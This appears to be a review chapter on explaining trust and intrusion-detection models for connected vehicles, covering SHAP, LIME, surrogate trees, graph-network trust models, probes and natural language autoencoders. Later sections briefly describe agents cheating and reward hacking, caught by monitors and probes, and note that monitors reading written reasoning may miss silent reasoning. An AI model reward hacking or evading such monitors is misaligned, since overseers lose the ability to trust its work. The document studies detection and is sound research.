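After a crash, the investigator may care less about shares than about what would have made A brake. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to answer such questions for people affected by automated decisions, who might want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. The method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

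λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The target output is y′, and d is the distance between the altered input and the original. The search starts with a small λ, which favours staying close to the original, and increases λ until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose the investigator keeps B's delivery and familiarity fixed and raises its plausibility from 0.2. The network's score is 0.45 at a plausibility of 0.4 and 0.60 at 0.58, so A would have trusted the warning at a plausibility slightly above 0.58. Raising the delivery ratio from 0.9 to 1 instead leaves the score at 0.20. The counterfactual therefore includes plausibility but not delivery, which had a positive share under SHAP. Anyone with the network can easily check the counterfactual by entering the altered message and reading the score.

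A decision may have several counterfactuals. A plausibility of 0.5 combined with a familiarity of 0.6 might also change the decision, and whether that is a smaller change depends on how the designer measures distance across different inputs. The search can also produce a message that no car could send, for example by changing the position but not the speed or heading. Designers can rule out such combinations, but they have to specify which ones are impossible.

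Publishing counterfactuals for a trust model is risky because the smallest change that would make A accept a true warning may also be the smallest that would make it accept a false one. If the explanation is that A would have trusted a position jump of less than 12 metres, an attacker learns to stay below 12 metres. None of the vehicle studies discussed below computed counterfactuals, although these would answer the investigator's question most directly.

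### Imitating the model with a tree

A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained on another model's decisions instead of the true labels. An engineer runs the network on many messages, records its trust decisions, and trains the tree to reproduce them. She then measures how often the tree and the network agree on new messages. To explain a single decision, she checks that the two agree on it, then follows the message's path through the tree.

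In the bachelor's thesis *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, Fu (2026) applied this method to messages sent between a car's electronic control units, which operate parts such as the brakes and engine. The units share wiring known as a CAN bus, and their messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a unit faces much the same problem as vehicle A. Fu trained a neural network on recordings from a car built in 2020. The network read windows of 64 consecutive messages, with 82 numbers for each message, and classified 96.1% of the windows correctly.

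The full surrogate tree had 95 nodes, but Fu pruned it to a single question: is the shortest gap between two messages with the same identifier on the same bus at most 3.41 milliseconds? Answering "attack" if so and "harmless" if not matched the network's decision on 96.1% of 10,000 new windows. (The match with the network's own accuracy is a coincidence.)

The one-question tree makes the network look simpler than it is. The network classified 8,904 of the 10,000 windows as harmless, so a tree that always answered "harmless" would have matched it 89% of the time. The one-question tree missed 376 of the 1,096 windows that the network flagged, or about a third. For those windows, the tree's explanation supports the opposite decision. An engineer who wants to understand alarms should therefore measure how often the tree agrees with the network on flagged windows, because harmless traffic dominates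 the overall agreement rate.

### Lists of inputs from vehicle classifiers

Researchers have applied these methods to vehicle classifiers for at least five years. An early example is XAI-AV, a design for trust management in autonomous vehicles that Mankodiya and colleagues published in 2021. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the VeReMi data and added explanation techniques. The forest was 98.43% accurate, compared with the 98.44% that earlier work had achieved by stacking several models. XAI-AV helped draw attention to explanation, but its main reported result was still accuracy.

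Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving model explainability for intrusion detection in VANETs with LIME*, also used a random forest, to detect intrusions in networks of vehicles (VANETs). They report 100% accuracy in the summary, but their count of 44,926 correct out of 45,000 gives 99.84%. LIME ranked minimum segment size, packets per second and destination port among the most important inputs.

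Hassan and colleagues explain what these quantities mean and why some of them might indicate an attack, but the list is of little use for understanding vehicles because the data came from a public collection of general network traffic. Its two attacks, Hulk and Slowloris, are designed to overwhelm web servers. The port number identifies the service a connection is addressed to. If every attack in the data targeted the same service, the forest could have learned to recognise the target instead of the attack. LIME's output was a reason to check this, but Hassan and colleagues do not report doing so.

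An explanation that lists a model's inputs is only as clear as those inputs. Patel and colleagues trained several models to detect false speed, engine, fuel and steering data inside a car. Their random forest was right about 99% of the time, and they used LIME to explain its decisions. For one attack, LIME highlighted DATA_3, with a value of −0.64, followed by DATA_7, DATA_0, DATA_1 and DATA_2. These appear to be the bytes of a message after rescaling. Patel and colleagues say this makes the model more transparent, but to understand the explanation, an engineer would need to know what each byte controls, and DATA_3 may hold something different in every type of message.

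Abburi and Jaekel, in *XAI Based Technique for Detecting and Understanding Position Falsification Attacks in VANET* (2025), also used vehicle-to-vehicle messages from VeReMi. No car appeared in both the training and test data. Their random forest had an F1 score of 92% for the attack that adds a fixed displacement to the true position.

Abburi and Jaekel published a LIME explanation of one message that the forest correctly rejected with 91% confidence. The three most influential inputs were the car's two position coordinates, 1,429.75 and 1,138.18, and its temporary identity, 106935. SHAP ranked the same three inputs highest across the data. They take this as evidence that position matters in detecting such attacks.

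More worryingly, a high ranking for coordinates may mean that the forest learned where the attackers happened to drive, since a coordinate gives a place on the simulated map and a fixed displacement can put a false position almost anywhere. The temporary identity is even harder to justify as an input, because it is an arbitrary number that has nothing to do with honesty. The forest could not simply have memorised the attackers, since no car appeared in both sets, but higher identity numbers did affect its output, which suggests that the simulator's numbering followed some pattern. The explanations revealed these important problems, but the accompanying discussion did not address them. An obvious next step would be to remove the identity and retrain the model.

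Abburi and Jaekel may not have needed a random forest. A single decision tree had an F1 score of 96% on the same attack, and it beat the forest on three of the five attacks. If the tree was small enough, they could have read its rules directly.

### When an explanation exposes a shortcut

LIME's best-known success was finding a fault of this kind. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) retells an example in which a random forest of 500 trees classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The forest was right 92.4% of the time, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault, but LIME showed that it relied on a quirk of the dataset that would not help with other writing.

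Fu found a likely shortcut in the car data and checked it with two methods. The full tree contained a branch that flagged a window as an attack if any of its messages came from one bus, can9. Of the 147 test windows that reached this branch, 140 contained attacks that misused the car's diagnostic functions, and the other seven were harmless. The branch might have been an artifact of the tree, so Fu applied SHAP to the network's decisions on those windows. The input for can9 ranked first of 82 inputs. It ranked 73rd in windows that the tree flagged for their timing and 58th in windows that the tree classified as harmless.

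The network detected 99.5% of the diagnostic attacks, one of its best scores, but it may have done so by recognising where they took place in the recordings. If so, it could raise an alarm over a harmless message on can9 and miss a diagnostic attack elsewhere. Fu proposes removing the input and retraining the network, which would show how much of the score depended on that input.

The explanations also helped explain the network's failures. For one replay attack, in which the attacker resends recorded messages, the network's raw output, before conversion to a probability, was 2.47, compared with an average of −6.91 for harmless traffic. SHAP attributed 8.28 of this difference to the time since the last message with the same identifier. That makes sense, because a resent message arrives between two regular ones and shortens the gap. For an attack with random contents, many bytes made moderate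 contributions instead.

The network missed 89% of windows containing attacks from a device that Fu's data source calls "V-mode", which is inserted into a cut in the wiring and can alter passing messages without adding extra ones. In one missed window, no input had a large positive share, and the timing input pushed the output towards "harmless". In another, several bytes pointed to an attack, but the probability was 0.782, just below the threshold of 0.785. Lowering the threshold would catch the second attack, but catching the first would require inputs that better represent message contents. Fu already knew from a count of errors by attack type that the network was weak on attacks that leave the timing alone. The shares helped explain why, and they separated two kinds of failure that need different fixes.

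### Explanations written by language models

Many people find plots of SHAP values hard to read, so some researchers ask a language model to turn them into prose. *Natural Language-Based Explainable Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks* (Machado, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) did this for attacks on a car's internal network and its Wi-Fi. The researchers used boosted trees to detect the attacks, summarised the trees' behaviour with SHAP, and gave the plots to ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the trees' inputs were named signals, such as the steering angle and the odometer reading, rather than the bytes that Patel and colleagues used.

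The three language models' explanations agreed on much of what the plots showed but not on whether the attackers were hiding. For an attack that sent forged vehicle data, ChatGPT's explanation described the messages as close imitations of normal traffic. Gemini's called the changes abrupt and easy to detect, with no sign of camouflage, and DeepSeek's mixed the two. Machado and colleagues describe the differences as complementary perspectives, but an investigator cannot act on contradictory answers. The plot could not have settled the matter, because SHAP measures what the detector relied on, not what the attacker intended. A large share might come from a crude forgery or from a subtle one that the detector happens to recognise well.

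Prompting the language models to infer the attacker's behaviour and goals from the most influential inputs encouraged this confusion. In an attack that sent random messages, readings from the heating and ventilation system ranked high. They may have ranked high because the attacker targeted that system, or because its readings normally change little, so that random values stand out. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that they had no automatic check for invented statements and no objective measure of an explanation's quality. They also consider the process too slow for real-time decisions and better suited to reviewing incidents afterwards.

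Language models do worse without SHAP or LIME results to work from. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?* (2026), Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues trained random forests on three network datasets. They gave GPT-5 and a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, descriptions of the inputs and 50 rows of data with the forest's predictions, and asked which inputs had influenced the forest most. On average, 67% of GPT-5's top three inputs and 33% of the smaller model's matched those from SHAP and LIME. On one dataset, SHAP gave almost no importance to the "user agent", the name of the program making a request, but both language models overrated it, apparently because it sounded relevant to an attack.

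Adding the SHAP and LIME results to the prompt substantially improved the match, as expected, since the prompt then contained the answer. In a survey of 38 people, 35 preferred one of the written explanations to the plots alone, but this preference does not show that the explanations were accurate.

A language model can misquote data even when they are in its prompt. In *eX-NIDS* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to explain why a detector had flagged certain network traffic. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 almost always referred to real inputs, but Llama 3 did so only about 80% of the time. Some explanations cited values that did not appear in the prompt. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but an investigator can automatically check every quoted number with any model.

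Some systems use a language model as the detector and also have it explain its labels. In *PA-JJAMA* (2025), Quintano, Qiang and Fu trained a version of Llama 3 to label messages inside a car. It made only two mistakes on data containing four types of attack. When prompted for reasons, it cited relevant features of a message but wrongly treated the field that gives the length of the data as part of the data. The training examples contained labels but no reasons, so the training did not tie the model's explanations to how it reached its labels. A one-line rule could have caught and explained one type of attack without error, because every false message in that attack had the identifier 0000.

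A language model can also explain the traffic scene rather than the detector's behavior. In *WIP* (2025), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues give a language model a structured description of a traffic situation, along with the US rules for road signs and signals, and ask it to explain what is anomalous. An investigator could use the explanation to judge whether a warning made sense under the traffic rules, but not to learn why A's network gave the warning a score of 0.20.

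A fixed template may be safer than free prose for explaining a trust decision. It could report the score, the threshold, the baseline and the three largest input shares in ordinary sentences, without speculating about motives. Machado and colleagues suggest comparing templates with generated text, since templates are somewhat less expressive but more reliable.

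## Explaining features that the model formed itself

SHAP can attribute A's refusal to low plausibility because "plausibility" already has a known meaning. If A's network reads raw messages instead, a list of influential inputs may contain only entries such as the x-coordinate from the ninth message. The decision depends on patterns across many messages, which the network stores in internal features that nobody has named, like the eight compressed numbers of the autoencoder described earlier. A model trained on a network of relationships has the same problem, since its raw data may be only who rated whom. To explain a decision, an engineer has to find out what the internal features represent, and then whether the decision depends on them.

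### How a graph neural network scores trust

A graph neural network works on a set of parties and the links between them, such as the ratings that users give each other. Each party starts with a list of numbers, often random ones, and the network repeatedly updates every list from those of its neighbours. A simplified update for B is

h′_B = ReLU(W₁h_B + W₂ Σ aᵥmᵥ).

Here h_B is B's current list, and the sum runs over every party v that has rated B. The message mᵥ combines v's list with v's rating of B, and aᵥ is the weight of that message. Training determines W₁ and W₂, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

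Suppose each list has only one number. B's is 0.2, W₁ is 0.5 and W₂ is 1. C's message is 0.8 with a weight of 0.75, and D's is −0.4 with a weight of 0.25. B's new number is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6.

A second round also brings in the opinions of those who rated C and D, because the first round changed C's and D's lists. After two or three rounds, a small neural network takes A's and B's lists and outputs a probability for each level of trust that A might place in B.

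EigenTrust passes information along links much as a graph neural network does, but every number it computes is a trust score at every step. The lists in a graph neural network usually hold dozens of numbers with no such defined meaning.

### Chains of trust in TrustGNN

*TrustGNN* (Huo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) builds a graph network on the idea that trust passes along chains, so if A trusts C and C trusts B, A has some reason to trust B. It uses the Advogato and PGP datasets, where the four levels of trust are "observer", "apprentice", "journeyer" and "master". Each link in a chain can have any of these levels, so there are 16 types of two-link chain.

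The model represents each level of trust as a rotation. It pairs up the numbers in a user's list so that each pair is a point on a plane, and each level rotates the points by learned angles. If "master" rotates a point by 30 degrees and "apprentice" rotates it by 50, a chain with one of each rotates it by 80. The model represents the same chain from the other end by rotating the points back.

Rotations of this kind give the same total in either order. A chain in which A rates C a master and C rates B an apprentice therefore produces the same rotation as one with the ratings swapped, although the two seem quite different as evidence about B. The model distinguishes them only through the separate weights it learns for each type of chain.

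Those weights include an attention score for each chain type, which sets how much that type contributes to a user's final list. In the earlier comparison, TrustGNN was only slightly more accurate than Guardian, a graph network that averages over neighbours. But attention seemed to help, since replacing it with a plain sum hurt performance more than either of the other two changes Huo and colleagues tried.

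Huo and colleagues illustrate their model with a chart of the five chain types with the highest attention scores on Advogato. Two "master" ratings in a row rank first, which makes sense. Some of the other four include a low rating, which they attribute to the large number of low ratings in the data.

The chart gives each chain type one score for all users, so it would look the same whether or not A trusted B. An investigator could list the chains that connect A to B and look up their scores, but would still not know how the final lists of numbers led to the prediction.

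### Time and false ratings in TrustGuard

TrustGNN ignores when a rating was given and assumes that every rating is honest. *TrustGuard* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) drops both simplifications. It uses ratings from Bitcoin-OTC, with 5,881 users, and Bitcoin-Alpha, with 3,775. About 10% of the ratings on Bitcoin-OTC and 6% on Bitcoin-Alpha express distrust. The study divides each site's record, which runs from 2010 to 2016, into ten equal periods.

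Within each period, TrustGuard updates a user's list from the lists of neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours whose lists resemble the user's own. Suppose three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Dividing by the total gives shares of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.3, the model discards the last neighbour and rescales the others to 0.53 and 0.47. The reasoning is that genuine trust tends to connect similar users, while attackers tend to attach themselves to users unlike them. (Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 for Bitcoin-Alpha and 0.5 for Bitcoin-OTC. At 0.5, the printed formula would discard all three neighbours, so the program presumably differs from it somewhere.)

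An attention mechanism then weights the periods and combines a user's lists across them. The table shows how well the model predicted later ratings, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The rival is whichever of two earlier graph networks did better.

| Prediction | TrustGuard, OTC | Best rival, OTC | TrustGuard, Alpha | Best rival, Alpha |
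|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, next period | 0.389 | 0.351 | 0.362 | 0.329 |
| Known users, next three periods | 0.330 | 0.295 | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| New users, next period | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.384 | 0.325 |

TrustGuard was ahead every time, though none of these scores would reassure anyone who had to brake on the strength of them.

To test attacks, Wang and colleagues gave each target as many fake ratings as it already had links. The similarity rule improved TrustGuard's score by about 7% under bad-mouthing and on-off attacks and 5% under ballot-stuffing. The attackers did not try to evade the rule, for example by first making themselves resemble the target, and Wang and colleagues leave such evasion to later work. The rule could also exclude an honest witness who has unusual connections.

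TrustGuard offers three kinds of visualization, one of which shows the weights that fake ratings receive. The similarity rule lowered their average weight from 0.249 to 0.147 under bad-mouthing and from 0.362 to 0.241 under ballot-stuffing. This mainly confirms that the rule works as designed. The weights also help explain a single decision. An investigator can see that the model ignored C's rating of B because of low similarity, but not why the two lists were dissimilar.

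Another figure plots attention over time, which roughly follows the number of ratings in each period. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the real rhythm of the market, but the pattern may simply reflect that busy periods contain more evidence. The plot shows which periods the model gave weight to, but not what happened in them.

The last picture is a toy example in which two chains of links connect one user to another, one indicating that the second user deserves trust and the other indicating the opposite. Each link is labeled with its similarity weight and its attention score. Without these numbers, 75% of 20 participants could not say whether the first user trusted the second. With them, 90% correctly answered that the first user distrusted the second, because the links in the distrusting chain had mostly larger numbers. So people can use the weights to find the answer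 in a graph of six users. The example does not show whether the model's real decisions, which combine hundreds of ratings through three rounds of updates, also follow the chain with mostly larger numbers.

### From traders to cars

Neither model's evidence comes from vehicles. Xu and colleagues expect graph networks to suit vehicles because they can capture constantly changing connections, but they also list differences between vehicles and social networks, including varying speeds and intermittent contact. Two cars may exchange messages for a few seconds, whereas a Bitcoin trader may keep one account for years. Each car will also soon have a new certificate, which would break the history that TrustGuard relies on.

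Cars also have no ready-made ratings of each other, so someone would have to define a good or bad rating, perhaps by the share of B's messages that passed A's plausibility checks. The hand-made metrics would then serve as the labels on the links. That would make a graph network for vehicles somewhat easier to explain than one trained on human opinions, since an investigator could at least find out what each link meant.

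### Finding the links behind one decision

GNNExplainer, which Rex Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce a particular decision. It gives each link a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the messages on that link by it, so that 0 switches the link off. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise, roughly,

−log(probability of the original decision) + λ × (sum of the numbers).

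The first term keeps the decision the same, and the second switches off every link that the decision doesn't need. A larger λ gives a shorter explanation. The method can also switch off unneeded entries in users' lists.

Suppose 12 parties have rated B and the model predicts that A should distrust B. GNNExplainer might show that C's rating alone produces the same prediction. This is much more useful to an investigator than a chart of chain types, because she can check C's rating. She might find that C had met B only once, or that C belonged to a group of bad-mouthers.

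But a link that is enough for a decision may not be necessary for it. If D gave B the same low rating as C, either rating alone would be enough for the model to refuse B, and the penalty on extra links favours reporting only one. An investigator who concluded that C had caused the refusal would be wrong, since the model would still have refused B without C's rating. She can check by deleting C's rating and rerunning the model, and then deleting D's as well. Wang and colleagues name GNNExplainer as the next step for TrustGuard because their own pictures lack detail about how TrustGuard works internally.

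### Whether attention weights explain anything

TrustGNN and TrustGuard both present attention weights as explanations. The practice predates both and led to a well-known dispute in language research. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that they could often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so changing them one case at a time shows little. One test they proposed was to train a version with all attention weights equal and see whether it performs worse.

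A message with a large weight can still have little influence. Suppose C's message to B has a weight of 0.9 and a content of 0.1, while D's has a weight of 0.1 and a content of −3. C contributes +0.09 and D contributes −0.3, so D influences the result more, even though a plot of the weights would make C look more important. After the first round of updates, C's message also contains information from C's neighbours, so a high weight on it may reflect one of them instead of C.

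TrustGuard passes the equal-weights test. A version that gave every period the same weight scored 0.357 on Bitcoin-OTC, compared with 0.389 for the full model. The weights therefore improve the score on average, but the model keeps most of its performance without them. The comparison cannot show whether the weights affected A's decision to refuse B.

### Giving internal features a name

Graph explanations only identify links, which a network that reads raw messages may not have. Researchers can instead look for familiar concepts among such a network's internal features. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2016. It is a weighted sum of internal features, trained to predict something the researcher already understands.

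One natural check is whether the learned features contain an older, hand-made metric. Suppose an engineer calculates plausibility by the usual formula for 10,000 recorded messages. She fits a weighted sum of the autoencoder's eight numbers to the results for 8,000 of them and tests it on the other 2,000. If the predictions are close, the eight numbers contain plausibility, or something very like it. Xu and colleagues claim both that learned models need no predefined criteria and that predefined metrics help explain them, but they do not reconcile the two claims. This check offers one way to do so, because engineers can use the metrics to describe the model's decision even though the metrics are no longer used to make it.

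An analyst who probes a network for a concept should repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe works equally well there, the information was already available from the inputs, and training did not make it easier to extract. A failed probe is inconclusive, because the network may represent the concept in a form that a weighted sum of its activations cannot extract.

A concept direction is derived from examples instead of a formula. The engineer collects messages with a position jump and messages without one, then finds the boundary that best separates the network's internal states for the two groups. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents "jump". In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published a method that measures whether a small step along such a direction raises or lowers the output, and in what share of cases.

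Both tools find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse features are an attempt to discover concepts without a list. The underlying idea is that a network may represent many more concepts than it has internal numbers by giving each concept its own direction. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them by rewriting the internal state h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

with perhaps thousands of directions d. Training penalises the strengths f so that only a few are above zero for any one message. The engineer then reads the messages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses a name, such as "car reports stopping just after a bend".

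The guess can be wrong, and some concepts may have no feature at all. Researchers also disagree about whether the extra step is necessary. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most individual neurons, even in very large models, are readable without further processing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons in language models as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe therefore still seems better when an engineer knows which metric she is looking for and can calculate it.

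### Present in the network, or used by it

Finding a concept does not prove that the network uses it. Suppose a network's internal state for B's message is just two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and the direction for "position jump" is (0.6, −0.8). The amount of "jump" in the state is

0.6 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Now take two networks that share this internal state but calculate the score from it differently:

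| Network | Formula for the score | Score | Score with "jump" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 − (0.6 × first − 0.8 × second) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.5 × (0.8 × first + 0.6 × second) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A probe detects the position jump equally well in both networks, because it uses only the internal state. To tell them apart, the engineer removes the concept by subtracting 0.2 times the direction from the state, which gives (0.88, 0.66), and lets the network finish its calculation. X's score rises to 0.50, so the jump was lowering it. Y's score stays the same, so Y did not use the jump, and an explanation of Y's decision that mentioned it would be unfaithful.

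This intervention test needs some care. Removing a random direction of the same size should have much less effect. If it doesn't, the effect may come from general damage to the network's state. Position jumps usually come with impossible speeds, so the direction for one may partly contain the other. An edited state may also be unlike any that a real message produces. To reduce that risk, the engineer can set the amount of "jump" in B's state to the amount from a real message without a jump.

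Language-model researchers already work this way. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI method for tracing bad behavior to sparse features. The method selects the features whose activity changed most after a model's faulty training, then generates many answers to test which of those features matter. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons could steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods could. This is evidence that the neurons influence behavior, which a detection score cannot provide.

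### Agents that judge one another's messages

Software agents built on language models read each other's messages but by default have no separate step for deciding whether to believe them. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for a trust signal inside the language model that reads the message. Its method, A-Trust, uses attention, which determines how much each word draws on earlier words. Many attention "heads" do this in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the main experiments, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

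He et al. defined six reasons to distrust a message: it can be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They assembled more than 20,000 messages, each with one of these faults or none. For each message, they measured how strongly the model's last position attended to it and averaged over the layers, which left 32 numbers. Six logistic regressions, one per fault, turn these numbers into probabilities, and the system blocks a message if any probability exceeds its threshold.

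In tests with four attack methods on science, programming, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages. A language model asked to rate the messages caught between 50% and 68%. A-Trust also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack, and the system's error rate on clean questions rose by up to 4.1 percentage points.

The system also removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over its last 20 queries. In the tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agents. An attacker that lied only half the time would probably avoid removal, as with the on-off attacks on older trust models.

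A-Trust can show a user that a message looks illogical rather than irrelevant, which is more useful than a score alone. The reasons for that judgment are harder to recover. Each regression is a readable weighted sum, but its inputs are 32 unlabeled averages. He and colleagues observe that head 21 is especially active for unclear messages and head 2 for irrelevant ones. However, heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so "head 21" is an average over 32 components that share only their number.

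The regressions may also have learned to recognise where the messages came from. The false statements come from one existing collection and the biased ones from another, while GPT-4o wrote the messages for the other four faults. A regression that separates false messages from the rest could partly be recognising the style of their collection. The good results against attacks on unrelated questions suggest that the regressions learned more than this. For factual accuracy, though, the system passes uncertain cases to another language model with access to Google Search, so those results are not due to attention alone.

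He et al. see a mismatch between a model's attention scores and the ratings it gives when asked, and they call this a form of hallucination. Their comparison does not establish this, because the attention scores came from Llama and the ratings from GPT-4o, and only the attention scores benefited from training on labelled examples. The main experiments also do not switch off attention heads to test whether the model's treatment of a message changes. Claiming that attention explains why an agent believed a message would require that test, although a reliable correlation is enough for detection.

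*eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with nlas* later made the comparison within a single language model, a monitor that judges whether another agent has cheated on a task. A tool translated the monitor's internal state into text. On some datasets, the translation revealed knowledge of the cheating better than the monitor's stated verdict did, so a model's internal state can contain relevant evidence that its answer leaves out. But the monitor's written reasoning was more useful than the translation.

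A trustor can also examine the internal state of the agent it is judging. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, fast enough to use while the agent is working. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has an interest in the result. The approach suits a company that monitors its own agents, but not a trustor dealing with a stranger's agent, because the stranger would have to grant access to the agent's internal state.

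### Translating internal activity into text

The translation tool in the monitor experiment is a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts with two copies of the language model being studied. One learns to describe an internal state in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The trained autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the internal states, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount.

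This training does not directly reward truth, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. If such a tool reported that an agent distrusted a message because its dates conflicted, an investigator could treat the conflict as a lead but should check the dates herself.

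The descriptions can lead researchers to causes that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

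Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested an intervention on a model that was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the description of its internal state to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into internal states, and added the difference to the model's own state. When the added difference was large enough, the model switched to "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time. The descriptions therefore capture something the model uses, but not reliably enough to assume they do so in a particular case. Sood compared two of these tools with linear probes in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, and the title states the main finding. The same distinction between information being present and being used separates networks X and Y.

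Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey considers translation into text one of the more tractable approaches, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on it. But the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

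Lindsey also explains that the work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. In the monitor experiment, written reasoning was more informative than translated internal states, but that advantage may not last.

None of this transfers easily to vehicle A. A natural language autoencoder begins as two copies of a model that already writes fluent text, but a network that turns position reports into a trust score cannot write text. The vehicle's engineers would have to use probes for the old metrics, followed by intervention tests. The intervention tests would at least take little compute, since the network is small enough to rerun thousands of times with a single concept removed.

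## Whether an explanation is true to the model

Suppose B truthfully warns of the stopped car beyond the bend, and A's network rejects the warning because B's temporary identity happens to be a high number. The network has learned a quirk of the simulator, as Abburi and Jaekel's random forest may have done. One explanation method correctly attributes the rejection to the identity number, while another attributes it to a small jump in B's position, which had no effect on the score.

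Only the explanation that names the identity number is faithful, but the network was wrong about B either way. The engineer might well prefer the unfaithful explanation, because a position jump is a sensible reason to reject a message, and she might even conclude that the faithful method is broken. Whether an explanation is true to the model, whether the model is right about the trustee and whether people find the explanation convincing are separate questions, and good evidence on one may not help answer the others.

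Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, a survey, attributes this to the model's inner workings being unknown. That reason only partly applies to a small trust network, where an engineer who has the weights can reproduce every step of the calculation but has no agreed way to condense thousands of multiplications into a list of three inputs. Each test of faithfulness reflects a different idea of what such a summary should preserve.

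### Testing an explanation

In a deletion test, the engineer replaces inputs with neutral values one at a time, starting with the input the explanation ranks highest, and reruns the network after each replacement. If the ranking is faithful, the score should move sooner than when she replaces inputs in random order. An insertion test starts from a neutral message and restores the inputs in order of rank.

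The earlier SHAP example shows that a deletion test can contradict a SHAP ranking even when the ranking is correct. SHAP ranked delivery, with a share of +0.10, above familiarity, with −0.075. But removing delivery alone leaves B's score at 0.20, while removing familiarity alone raises it to 0.30. The deletion test measures only the effect of removing a feature from the full message, whereas a SHAP share averages the feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

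Deletion also creates messages unlike any that a car would send, so the score may move because the network is reacting to their strangeness. And if a position jump and an impossible speed would each be enough for a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. A variant by Hooker and colleagues retrains the model without the top inputs, which avoids the strange messages but tests a different model. If the original network used only the jump, the new one can learn to use the speed instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and the jump wrongly appears not to have mattered.

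To test stability, the engineer changes B's message very slightly, checks that the score has barely moved, and recomputes the explanation. Some methods give different explanations even for an unchanged message, so she needs to know how much of the difference is chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how SHAP and LIME explanations change when a model receives people's ages in coarser steps. It first compares repeated runs on the original data, and counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between those runs. It also records whether the model's output changed, because if it did, the explanation probably should change too.

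An explanation method can pass every stability test without being faithful, for example by always giving position as the reason, whatever the message. A faithful method might also fail a stability test, because a network's score can jump from 0.2 to 0.7 at a single value of plausibility, and explanations on either side of that value should differ.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a cruder check for image classifiers in 2018. The engineer replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputes the explanation at each step. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Some popular methods for highlighting parts of an image failed this check. SHAP and LIME should usually pass, because they work from the network's outputs, which change when the weights are randomized. But a wrong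 explanation can also pass if it changes with the weights.

The engineer can also test the explanation method on a model whose rule she already knows. She builds a model that refuses a message exactly when the position jumps by more than a set distance, then checks whether the explanation names the jump and nothing else. She has to build the rule into the model directly, because a network trained on data that follow the rule may learn a different rule that fits the data equally well.

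*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment of this kind with a model that predicted reoffending from race alone. SHAP and LIME both identified race as the most important input, but both could miss it in a version of the model built to hide its dependence on race. Recovering a planted rule from a simple model that isn't built to hide it is therefore a minimum requirement, and most trained networks are much more complex than a single rule.

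### Six scores on vehicle data

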